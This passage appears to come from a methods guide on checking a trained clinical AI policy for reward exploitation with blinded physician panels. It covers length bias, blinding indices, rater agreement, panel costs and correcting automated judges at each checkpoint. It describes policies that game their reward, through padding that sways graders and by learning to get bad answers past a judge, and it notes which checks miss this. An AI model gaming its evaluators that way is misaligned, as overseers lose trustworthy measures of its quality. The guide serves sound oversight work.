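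**Grading both versions.** One group of physicians compares the original answers, and another compares edited versions without the filler. If the policy wins 57% of the original comparisons and 66% of the edited ones, its medical content has probably improved and its padding hides some of the gain. This option is the most informative and the most expensive. With 200 comparisons for each version, the difference of 9 points has a standard error of 4.8, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. A physician also has to check that the editor has not corrected or introduced any errors.

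To make length-matched pairs, evaluators draw several answers from each model and compare those closest in length. The answers need no editing, but the matched ones are atypical. If the policy usually writes three times as much as the baseline, a matched pair combines one of the policy's shortest answers with one of the baseline's longest, and the comparison leaves out the padded answers that most need checking.

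**Adjusting for length in the analysis.** Physicians grade the original answers, and a regression estimates how much length affected their choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \log\frac{L_{\text{policy}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the policy's answer wins, and each $L$ is a length in words. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so $a$ gives the policy's expected win rate. Suppose the policy's answers are three times as long and win 57% of comparisons, and that $b$ is 0.5, which means physicians tend to prefer longer answers. Then $a = 0.28 - 0.5 \times \log 3 = -0.27$, and the policy would win only 43% of comparisons at equal length.

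Adjusting for length needs no extra grading, but if the policy never writes short answers, the 43% is a guess at how such answers would be graded. Longer answers can also contain more useful content. The lawyers studied by Harasta and colleagues rated the 250-word document as more correct than the 200-word one in 34 cases and less correct in only 9, but the longer document also set out the debt in more detail. Subtracting the effect of length would remove the credit for such detail as well as for filler. The unadjusted result on the original answers should therefore be the test of whether the policy has improved, and the other figures can help explain why.

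### Testing the blind

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* points out that most clinical trials never check whether their blind worked. The usual check is to ask people which group they think a patient was in. In expert grading, the coordinator can show physicians some of the answers again and ask whether each came from the trained policy or the baseline, with "don't know" as a third choice. Because the question reveals what the study is about, the coordinator should ask it only after a physician has finished all their grading.

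Suppose that physicians guess the source of 200 answers, each from a different pair.

| True source | Guessed policy | Guessed baseline | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (100 answers) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Baseline (100 answers) | 30 | 45 | 25 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain two measures that summarize such a table. Bang's index treats each source separately:

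$$\text{Bang} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The blinding index is 0 when correct and wrong guesses balance, 1 when every guess is correct and −1 when every guess is wrong. It is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40, for the policy's answers and (45 − 30)/100, or 0.15, for the baseline's. Values between −0.2 and 0.2 are commonly considered acceptable, so physicians recognized the policy's answers too often, but the baseline's index was within the limit.

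James's index combines both sources in one number. With two sources, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{James} = \frac{1 + d + (1-d)\,k}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{w_{\text{observed}}}{w_{\text{expected}}} - 1$$

where $d$ is the share of "don't know" responses and $w$ is the share of wrong guesses among the rest. The expected share is what would result if guesses had nothing to do with the true source. The index runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know", and values above 0.5 conventionally count as success.

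In the example, $d$ is 45/200, or 0.225. Of the 155 guesses, 50 were wrong, so $w_{\text{observed}}$ is 0.323. Physicians guessed "policy" 90 times and "baseline" 65 times. Of these guesses, 80 were about the policy's answers and 75 were about the baseline's. The expected share of wrong guesses is therefore $(65 \times 80 + 90 \times 75)/155^2$, or 0.497. So $k$ is −0.35 and the index is 0.48, just below the cutoff.

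Both indices improve when graders are reluctant to guess. If half of those who guessed had answered "don't know" instead, and the rest had been as accurate as before, James's index would rise to 0.74 and Bang's index for the policy would fall to 0.20, making the blinding look sound. Evaluators can ask anyone who answers "don't know" for a best guess and report those guesses separately.

A high value of Bang's index doesn't prove that style revealed the source, because physicians may guess from quality. Suppose they see no stylistic cues, assume that training helps, and attribute whichever answer they prefer to the policy. If they prefer the policy's answer in 64% of pairs, they will guess correctly 64% of the time, and the index will be 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28, for both sources. The rule of thumb would classify this as a failed blind, even though the physicians have only noticed that the policy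 is better. The study by Krichevsky and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because its graders may have recognized GPT-3.5 by the length of its answers or by errors such as describing an insulin product as a painkiller.

Beliefs about the source may influence graders even when they guess it no better than chance. The clinicians in the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues were right only 45% of the time, yet they preferred the reply they believed to be the expert's in 93.55% of cases. They may have trusted replies they thought were an expert's, or assumed that the replies they liked were an expert's. This preference doesn't necessarily favor either source. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that when beliefs are unrelated to the true source, the resulting bias is often negligible.

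Pairs that physicians graded "no difference" can help show whether they guess which answer the policy wrote from its style or from its quality. If they guess only from quality, they should be right on about half of these pairs, and clearly better guesses would suggest that they recognized the policy's style. With 40 such pairs, they would need at least 27 correct guesses for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so evaluators may have to combine several rounds to detect style recognition that is less frequent.

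## How far experts agree with one another

Two physicians may grade answers differently even when they can't tell which model wrote them. One might prefer the policy's bicarbonate advice because the dose is right, while the other prefers the baseline's because it mentions potassium. A win rate averages over such disagreements. If they are common, the measured rate can be far from the true one, and the developer may need more graders, more outputs or a different question.

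### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for chance. Two physicians who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

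Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of outputs that each grader flags. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the graders agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more graders.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can count grades of 2 and 7 as a larger disagreement than grades of 6 and 7, and it can be calculated when some grades are missing. It therefore suits a panel of twenty physicians who each rate a different part of the sample from 1 to 7. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss' kappa as the most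 flexible measures for different numbers of graders and categories.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no verdict, it uses $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of outputs that the graders flag. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this estimate cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's approaches 1 when nearly all verdicts are the same.

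The choice matters most when graders look for something rare. Suppose two physicians search the same 100 outputs for exploits. Both flag the same 2, each flags 4 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 90.

| Measure | Value | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | Preferences between two models that win about equally often |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | Two graders, and verdicts that are all fairly common |
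| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | Several graders, missing grades or ratings on a scale |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | Lopsided verdicts, when the consistency of the whole set matters more than the rare cases |
| Agreement on flags | 0.33 | A search for rare faults |

Each physician flags 6% of the outputs, so chance agreement under kappa is $0.06^2 + 0.94^2$, or 88.7%, and the observed 92% is only slightly higher. Under AC1, chance agreement is 11.3%. The last row shows more simply that when one physician flags an output, the other also flags it in one case out of three.

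For a panel whose job is to find exploits, kappa is a more accurate measure than AC1, although statisticians call its low value here a paradox because the physicians agree on nearly everything. If each physician had flagged six outputs at random, their expected agreement would still give an AC1 of 0.87, so 0.91 is weak evidence that they recognize the same faults. The common verbal labels don't help either. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the usual scale for kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but notes that the scale's inventors admitted the cutoffs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1.

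Kappa has its own weakness, since a single flag can change it a lot when there are so few. If one physician had flagged one more of the outputs that the other flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42, and its label would have changed from "fair" to "moderate".

Agreement scores for the same graders also depend on the sample. Suppose 4% of outputs are exploitative, and each physician independently flags 70% of those and about 3% of the sound ones. This would produce roughly the counts above. If half the outputs were exploitative and the physicians flagged at the same rates, their percent agreement would fall to 76% and AC1 to 0.55, while kappa would rise to 0.48. Agreement in a round where evaluators include extra suspicious outputs is therefore not comparable with agreement in an ordinary round.

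### Agreement in practice

Experts agree only moderately when they judge professional work as a whole. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI models' work with that of human professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Three experts graded each piece of work by a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

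Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated agreement between two experts with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ as $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an automated grader and the experts. If a model wins about half its comparisons, chance agreement is about 50%, so 71% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable for scores with a middle value, although alpha can handle ordered scores.

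They also took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's work. The new experts could see from the rating form that an earlier expert had preferred the human's work, which probably made them less likely to favor the model's.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Part of this agreement is due to chance, because two graders who each independently choose the human's work at random 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of comparisons. The pattern is still a reason to expect agreement below 71% in a training check when the policy and its baseline give similar answers.

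Physicians do only a little better when they mark whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* puts disagreement among that benchmark's physicians at about 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) also gives their macro-F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. Each of the two scores that macro-F1 averages, one for "met" and one for "not met", has the form

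$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If one physician's verdicts are treated as correct, $TP$ is the number of verdicts of that kind that both physicians give, $FP$ is the number that only the other physician gives, and $FN$ is the number that only the first gives. *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes that it makes no difference which physician is treated as correct. Two physicians who guessed independently at the same overall rates would score about 0.5, so the panel agreed only slightly better than chance on the worst theme. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, near the top of the range of their scores against one another.

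*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports similar results. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.512. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the criteria were met roughly half the time. Kappa is therefore low because the physicians read many criteria or answers differently, not because one verdict was rare.

Better prompts can remove some of this disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high where the uncertainty was reducible, meaning that a better prompt could address it. But reducible uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

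Experts disagree far more when they also choose the grading criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from business-school cases. Three annotators with experience grading such cases checked the automated scoring. They read the same question and instructor's solution, and each wrote a rubric before seeing the model's answer or the automated rubric. Each then graded the answer with their own rubric. On the ten answers that all three graded, only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within 10 percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

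Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. The annotators later rated all the automated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96% of comparisons they called the automated rubric either strongly aligned with their own or different but still valid. Experts who would have given an answer quite different scores can still all find the same rubric reasonable, so asking them whether a rubric looks acceptable is a poor test of whether it captures what they would have looked for.

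By contrast, agreement was nearly complete on a benchmark of professional tasks that require reading files such as blueprints, charts and scans. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts grade one deliverable for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. The experts gave a pass or fail on each criterion and explained their verdicts in writing. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, weighted by the importance of the criterion, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

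Singh and colleagues had removed the less important criteria and trimmed redundant ones that good answers passed. About 66% of the remaining verdicts were passes, so the high agreement doesn't come from nearly everything passing. But 99.8% agreement leaves almost no room for slips of attention or differences of opinion, so it would be unwise to plan a clinical panel around that figure.

### Why narrow criteria bring agreement

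To agree on an overall judgment, two experts have to agree on what matters in the case, whether the answer provides it, and how to weigh the answer's strengths against its faults. With a narrow criterion, they only have to agree on whether the answer meets it. The criteria in Singh and colleagues' study state the expected value, the allowed tolerance or the required field, so an expert compares the deliverable with a specification.

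Suppose the policy's answer shows the full bicarbonate calculation but omits potassium, while the baseline's answer skips the calculation but includes a warning about potassium. Two physicians could agree on every grading criterion and still prefer different answers, because one values a dose that a colleague can check and the other worries more about the patient's heart rhythm.

In the narrow version, the rubric's author settled the disagreement by choosing what to include and how many points each item should carry. Another author might have chosen differently, as the three business annotators did. HealthBench's criteria fall between these cases. Judging whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral involves only one feature, but physicians can still disagree about what counts as clear.

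High agreement is a bad reason to have experts grade with the training rubric, because they can agree on every item and still miss a fault the rubric leaves out. Agreement on overall judgments is low partly because experts are free to raise faults that nobody put in the rubric.

Evaluators can still reduce avoidable disagreement. They can tell physicians where the patient is and who will act on the advice, since an answer that suits an intensive care unit may be dangerous at home. They can also run a practice round to see whether graders read the scale the same way. The trainer should correct misunderstandings of the grading form but not medical opinions, because graders who learn to agree with the trainer will also learn the trainer's blind spots.

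### What disagreement does to the verdict

A simple model shows what 71% agreement could mean. Assume that one answer in each pair is truly better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently identifies the better answer with probability $a$. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

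With $A = 0.71$, each grader is right about 82% of the time. If the policy's answer is truly better in a share $p$ of pairs, the measured win rate is

$$m = p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)$$

Random errors pull every result toward 50%, because when most pairs favor one model, more of the errors will count against it than for it. A true rate of 60%, for example, can appear as about 56.5%.

Disagreement among experts makes real changes harder to detect. The earlier estimate of 194 comparisons assumed that the panel's own preferences split 60/40. If the policy is truly better in 60% of cases but the panel prefers it in only 56.5%, the same test needs about 465 comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of three graders helps, because the majority is right about 92% of the time, which raises the measured rate to 58.4%.

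#### When graders share an error

The model assumes that graders make mistakes independently, but physicians who trained together or who all respond to the same confident tone won't. Suppose that in 10% of pairs something about the worse answer misleads every grader, while on the other pairs they err independently as before. The same 71% agreement would then imply that each grader is right 72% of the time overall, not 82%. A majority of three would be right 80% of the time instead of 92%, and no panel, however large, could be right more than 90% of the time.

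Shared errors can also favor one side. If the policy's answer is truly better in 45% of pairs, and in another 10% its padding persuades every grader to choose its worse answer, the other 90% of pairs are evenly split. The graders' independent mistakes cancel out in those pairs, so the measured win rate is 55%. Hiring more physicians would make this figure more precise without correcting it. This is a serious concern in a check on reward exploitation, because training may have rewarded the policy for the same features that mislead readers.

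#### When there is no better answer

Some pairs may also have no better answer. The same 71% agreement would result if all experts agreed on 42% of pairs and the other 58% were matters of taste, on which any two experts agree half the time. Extra graders would then not help, because one grader is enough for the clear pairs and the rest have no better answer to find.

The same physicians can regrade some pairs a few weeks later, in a new order, to help separate these explanations. A physician who often reverses a preference is probably unsure or careless. If a physician repeats a preference while colleagues repeat the opposite one, that physician has a different standard, and the developer should find out what it is.

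### More graders or more outputs

A panel with time for a fixed number of judgments can grade many outputs once each or have several physicians grade each of a smaller number. In the simple model above, detecting a true 60% advantage takes about 465 outputs with one grader each, or about 280 outputs with three graders each. The second plan needs about 840 judgments, so using one grader per output is much more efficient if new cases are freely available.

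Preparing cases usually takes work too. If preparing a fresh case takes as much work as $c$ judgments, the total work is $465(1 + c)$ judgments with one grader and $280(3 + c)$ with three. Using three graders per output therefore takes less work overall when $c$ is above about 2, meaning a case takes more than about twice as much work to prepare as to grade once. This may well be true of the tasks used by Patwardhan and colleagues, which took a professional 9.5 hours on average to complete. It is less likely to be true of a one-paragraph clinical question.

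When exploits are rare, it is even more important to grade many different outputs. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain an exploit and that each physician independently notices half of these. With 300 judgments, a panel that grades 300 outputs once each has a 78% chance of flagging at least one exploit. If three physicians grade each of 100 outputs instead, the chance is 58% when one physician's flag is enough and 39% when a majority must flag the output.

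Evaluators can't measure agreement if every output has only one grader. A reasonable compromise is to have one physician grade most outputs and several grade a random subset. If two physicians grade the same 100 outputs and agree on 71% of them, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish moderate agreement from near-unanimity. The subset must be random, because physicians will disagree more than usual about outputs chosen for their difficulty.

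### Averages, adjudication and lone objections

Evaluators have to decide what to record when physicians disagree. Averaging counts two votes against one as two thirds of a win, so a split vote has less influence than a unanimous one. In adjudication, another expert reads the arguments and decides. Averaging is usually the better choice for an average win rate. It uses every grader's opinion, and in the simple model it needs about as many outputs as a majority vote.

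Adjudication makes more sense for questions of fact, such as whether an answer gives a safe dose, because one physician may have checked something the others overlooked. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent, while leaving the decision to one person gives that person undue influence. Their paper, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. An adjudicator should see the physicians' written reasons but not their names or seniority, and should be free to conclude that the question has no settled answer.

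Suppose an emergency physician, a surgeon and a nephrologist all read an answer that treats acidosis correctly but worsens low potassium in a way that usually only a kidney specialist would notice. The nephrologist flags such answers 90% of the time, and the other two each flag them 10% of the time. A majority vote would catch only 17% of them. Adding competent generalists to the panel can therefore make it worse at finding this exploit.

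If a single flag were enough to count an answer as an exploit, the panel would catch 92% of exploits. But with each physician wrongly flagging 4% of sound answers, at least one would flag about 11.5% of them. It is better to have a specialist in the relevant field review any flagged answer, which would mean about a dozen reviews in a sample of 100 mostly sound answers.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* recommends keeping the full set of verdicts instead of reducing them to one "correct" label. With only a single label, readers can't distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. For a training check, the full set also shows who disagrees. If nephrologists prefer the baseline on kidney cases while everyone else prefers the policy, the policy may have learned to satisfy people who don't know the subject well.

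Physicians may disagree even when there is no exploit, because one is stricter than the rest or because two specialties follow different guidelines. Comparing each physician with the others can reveal an unusually strict or careless grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three senior physicians who could not see each other's verdicts, and compared each with the other two when those two agreed. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided the criterion. A grader who does badly across all kinds of cases may need more training, but one who differs only on cases in their own specialty may be the most useful member of the panel.

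Evaluators should also separately report outputs on which the graders never agree. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample report in which three graders discuss their differences for 15 minutes and drop the question if they still disagree. Dropping it may be acceptable when a badly written question caused the disagreement, but in a search for exploits this could remove the subtlest cases from the results.

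### What to report

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers how evaluations are reported, not how good they are, but its rules on human grading transfer easily to a clinical panel. At a minimum, evaluators must report the graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation, the instructions they received, whether grading was blind, and whether agreement was high. For full credit, evaluators must also report the number of graders and how they were recruited, the number of independent graders per item, how disagreements were settled, and a suitable agreement statistic.

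A single statistic is not enough to show how far experts agree. A developer who reported only the AC1 of 0.91 from the search for exploits would mislead readers, and one who reported only the kappa of 0.29 would hide how few flags it was based on. The four counts (2, 4, 4 and 90) fit on one line and let readers calculate whichever measure they want. A fixed pass mark, such as a kappa of 0.6, would be unwise without the counts.

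The report should give agreement separately for preferences, safety flags and rubric items, because high agreement on rubric items could make the overall judgments look more reliable than they are. It should use the grades from before any discussion, because graders' judgments nearly always become more similar after they talk to each other. If the panel grades many checkpoints, agreement at each one is worth reporting. If agreement falls, some physicians may have noticed a new fault, or the answers may only have become harder to tell apart. The graders' written reasons can help show which.

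None of these figures measures accuracy. Two physicians who passed every output would agree perfectly but catch no exploits, and two who flagged different real exploits would seem unreliable even though their flags were correct. Comparing physicians with adjudicated labels can hide this problem. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final adjudicated labels. The last two average 0.878, which is what simple arithmetic, $(1 + 0.756)/2$, predicts if every verdict the physicians shared counts as correct and an adjudicator sides with one of them on the rest. Under that rule, if both physicians overlooked the potassium, their verdicts would still count as correct.

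## What an expert judgment costs, and how automated judges can stretch it

Someone has to pay for every extra grader and every extra output. The cost of one round of grading is roughly

$$C = m \times k \times h \times w + T + A + D$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs, $k$ the number of graders per output, $h$ the hours per judgment and $w$ the hourly rate. $T$ covers recruitment and training, $A$ covers adjudication, and $D$ is whatever the developer loses while waiting for the result.

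### The price of one checkpoint

Detecting a 60/40 preference takes 194 comparisons. If three experts judge each one, and each judgment takes an hour, a little less than in GDPval, grading one checkpoint takes 582 hours. That is more than twice the 225 hours experts spent on Goel and colleagues' study of research plans.

Most published rates come from one company, Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models. Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour on its website, according to Fortune (2026), and Bethan Staton's profile in the Financial Times gives $95. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a general listing that names lawyers, doctors and PhDs among past contributors, offers $50 to $140. Specialist listings vary more. gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, found $60 to $80 for biology PhDs with laboratory experience and $200 for physicians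 and physician assistants. A listing copied on the job board Mozibox offers radiologists $290 to $340 to evaluate language models. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers at about $31.

| Graders | Pay per hour (dollars) | One checkpoint, 582 hours (dollars) | Ten checkpoints (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 60–80 | 35,000–47,000 | 350,000–470,000 |
| Lawyers, doctors and others on the general listing | 50–140 | 29,000–81,000 | 290,000–810,000 |
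| Average Mercor expert | 86 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Physicians | 200 | 116,000 | 1.2 million |
| Radiologists | 290–340 | 169,000–198,000 | 1.7–2.0 million |

These are mostly advertised rates, and the physicians' 200 dollars was for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, which may pay more per hour than weeks of grading. But the developer pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that payments to contractors are 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so a client's bill is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the figures in the table.

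The time each judgment takes is just as uncertain. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives the only other figure, about two hours per question at 100 dollars an hour, but those experts were writing answers, not grading them. Grading answers to short clinical questions should be much quicker. At ten minutes per answer, or 20 minutes per pair, grading one checkpoint would take 194 hours and cost about 39,000 dollars in physicians' pay.

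The delay in getting expert grades can matter more than their price. According to Fortune, some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Twenty physicians working 10 hours a week would need almost three weeks to complete 582 hours of grading, whereas the main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took a day and a half. To finish the grading in one working day, the developer would need 73 physicians. On a short run, expert grades arrive too late to stop the training and can only help the developer decide which checkpoint to keep or whether to repair the reward. They are more useful as a live check on runs that last for months.

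Repeated rounds add a cost that a single evaluation doesn't have. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by people, warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that testing newer models gets harder as the organization loses access to the original experts. A developer who plans ten rounds has to either pay to keep the same physicians available or pay replacements to regrade some old pairs so the two groups can be compared.

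Recruitment also costs more because the graders must be independent of the reward. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors grade AI work with detailed rubrics so that models can learn how people make decisions. The same marketplace may therefore supply both the people who help train a model and the people who check it, so the developer has to screen for overlap.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert grades

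An automated judge can score thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of a physician's time, but its average score may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses expert grades to estimate that error and remove it.

1. The judge scores all $N$ outputs.
2. Experts grade $n$ of them, chosen at random.
3. On those $n$ outputs, the evaluators average the difference between the judge's score and the expert's grade.
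4. They subtract this difference from the judge's average on all $N$ outputs.

If $f_i$ is the judge's score for output $i$ and $e_i$ the expert's grade, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - e_i)$$

Suppose the judge prefers the clinical policy to its baseline in 70% of 5,000 pairs. Physicians grade 200 of these pairs and prefer the policy in 60%, while the judge prefers it in 69% of the same 200. The judge overstates the policy's win rate by 9 points, so the corrected win rate is 70 − 9, or 61%.

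Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-e}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{f-e}^2$ that of the differences. The formula treats the graded outputs as separate from the other $N$, which makes little difference when $N$ is much larger than $n$. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how consistently the judge errs. A judge that was always exactly 9 points too generous would add nothing to it, while one that was right on average but erratic would add a lot.

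The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make it less precise than the expert grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar e_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar e_n$ is the experts' average, $\bar f_n$ the judge's average on the same outputs, and $\bar f_N$ its average on the large set. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original estimate. The judge's two averages show whether the physicians' sample happened to be more or less favorable to the policy than usual. In the example, the judge's average was slightly lower on the graded pairs than overall, so the physicians' 60% should rise a little.

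With the best weight and a very large $N$, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) \approx (1 - \rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the experts' grades and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's scores and those grades. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the variance, so the 194 comparisons fall to about 99. The number of outputs the judge scores matters too. By the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for a limited supply, physicians would have to grade about 109 pairs if the judge scored another 1,000, and about 138 if it scored only another 200.

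A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach. When both models win about equally often, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 0.7 requires 85% agreement with the physicians. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 and would save only 10% of the expert grades. The experts' own inconsistency also limits the savings. If each expert identifies the better answer 82% of the time, as in the simple model, even a perfect judge would agree with any one expert only 82% of the time and would save about 42% of the grades.

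Evaluators also have to estimate the best weight, and *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that with few expert grades, noise in this estimate can reduce the savings. They can instead use a weight from an earlier checkpoint. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the final estimate stays unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the expert grades, so an outdated weight only makes it less precise.

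The experts' sample must be random, however. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the method fails when the chance that an output has an expert grade depends on the grade itself. This could easily happen if physicians run out of time and skip the longest answers. If padding is the policy's main fault, the correction will then be too small.

### A protocol built on this method

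In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose a protocol for companies deciding whether an AI system is good enough to use. An automated judge scores every output, at least two blinded practitioners grade a random subset, and a third settles their disagreements. The company sets its thresholds before anyone sees the results and bases its decision on the cautious end of the confidence interval. For a measure near 85%, 196 graded units give an interval of about 5 points on either side.

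The protocol is still a proposal. Ali and colleagues tried parts of it at a global bank, but they didn't record sample sizes or agreement between graders, some graders were not blind, and nobody used the judge correction. The pilot's human grades therefore can't show how well the correction works.

One of its rules would work poorly for a training check. A measure can count toward a decision only if Cohen's kappa reaches 0.6, and otherwise the company has to revise the rubric. The agreement in GDPval corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4, so this rule would probably exclude experts' overall preference, even though that measure is the most likely to reveal a gap in the rubric. The rule that any change to the model, its prompts or its tools triggers a new evaluation is a better one to copy, because every training checkpoint is a changed model.

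### Why every checkpoint needs its own correction

Using the correction from one early checkpoint for the rest of the run hides exploitation, even if that checkpoint was graded thoroughly, as the three checkpoints from the Thresholdout example show.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate for the policy | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Physicians' win rate | 50% | 64% | 57% |
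| Judge minus physicians | 2 points | 2 points | 18 points |
| Estimate using the correction from checkpoint 1 | 50% | 64% | 73% |
| Estimate using a new correction each time | 50% | 64% | 57% |

The old correction works at the second checkpoint, so the developer might trust it. At the third checkpoint, it turns a fall of 7 points into a rise of 9. Having the judge score more pairs would make this result look more precise without fixing the error.

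Methods that correct for the judge's error rates have the same weakness. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity the share of bad answers that it rejects. If both are known, the true share of good answers is

$$\frac{\text{accepted share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using these two rates and claims that its method is robust to distribution shift. That is plausible when only the share of good answers changes at a later checkpoint. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 60% of the policy's answers are good. The judge accepts 62%, and the formula correctly returns 60%. Later, only 50% of the answers are good, but the policy has learned to get half of its bad answers accepted, which lowers the judge's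 specificity to 50%. The judge now accepts 70%, and with the old rates the formula returns 71%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of drift with their weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) likewise argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's bias can vary so much between models that evaluators comparing them have to estimate it again for each one.

A fresh correction also estimates the bias term in the formula that Wang and colleagues use, as long as the physicians are right on average. Evaluators can therefore plot the correction from round to round as a measure of exploitation.

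With 200 expert grades at each of two checkpoints and a judge like the one in the 70% example, the change in the correction has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The panel would usually detect growth of 12 points or more, so it would probably notice the jump from 2 to 18. Detecting smaller changes would take many more grades. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a stricter standard in its experiments, counting exploitation as having begun once the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted is 5 points above its starting level at two checks in a row. Those checks come every 10 training steps and use reference labels for correctness, which a clinical panel doesn't have.

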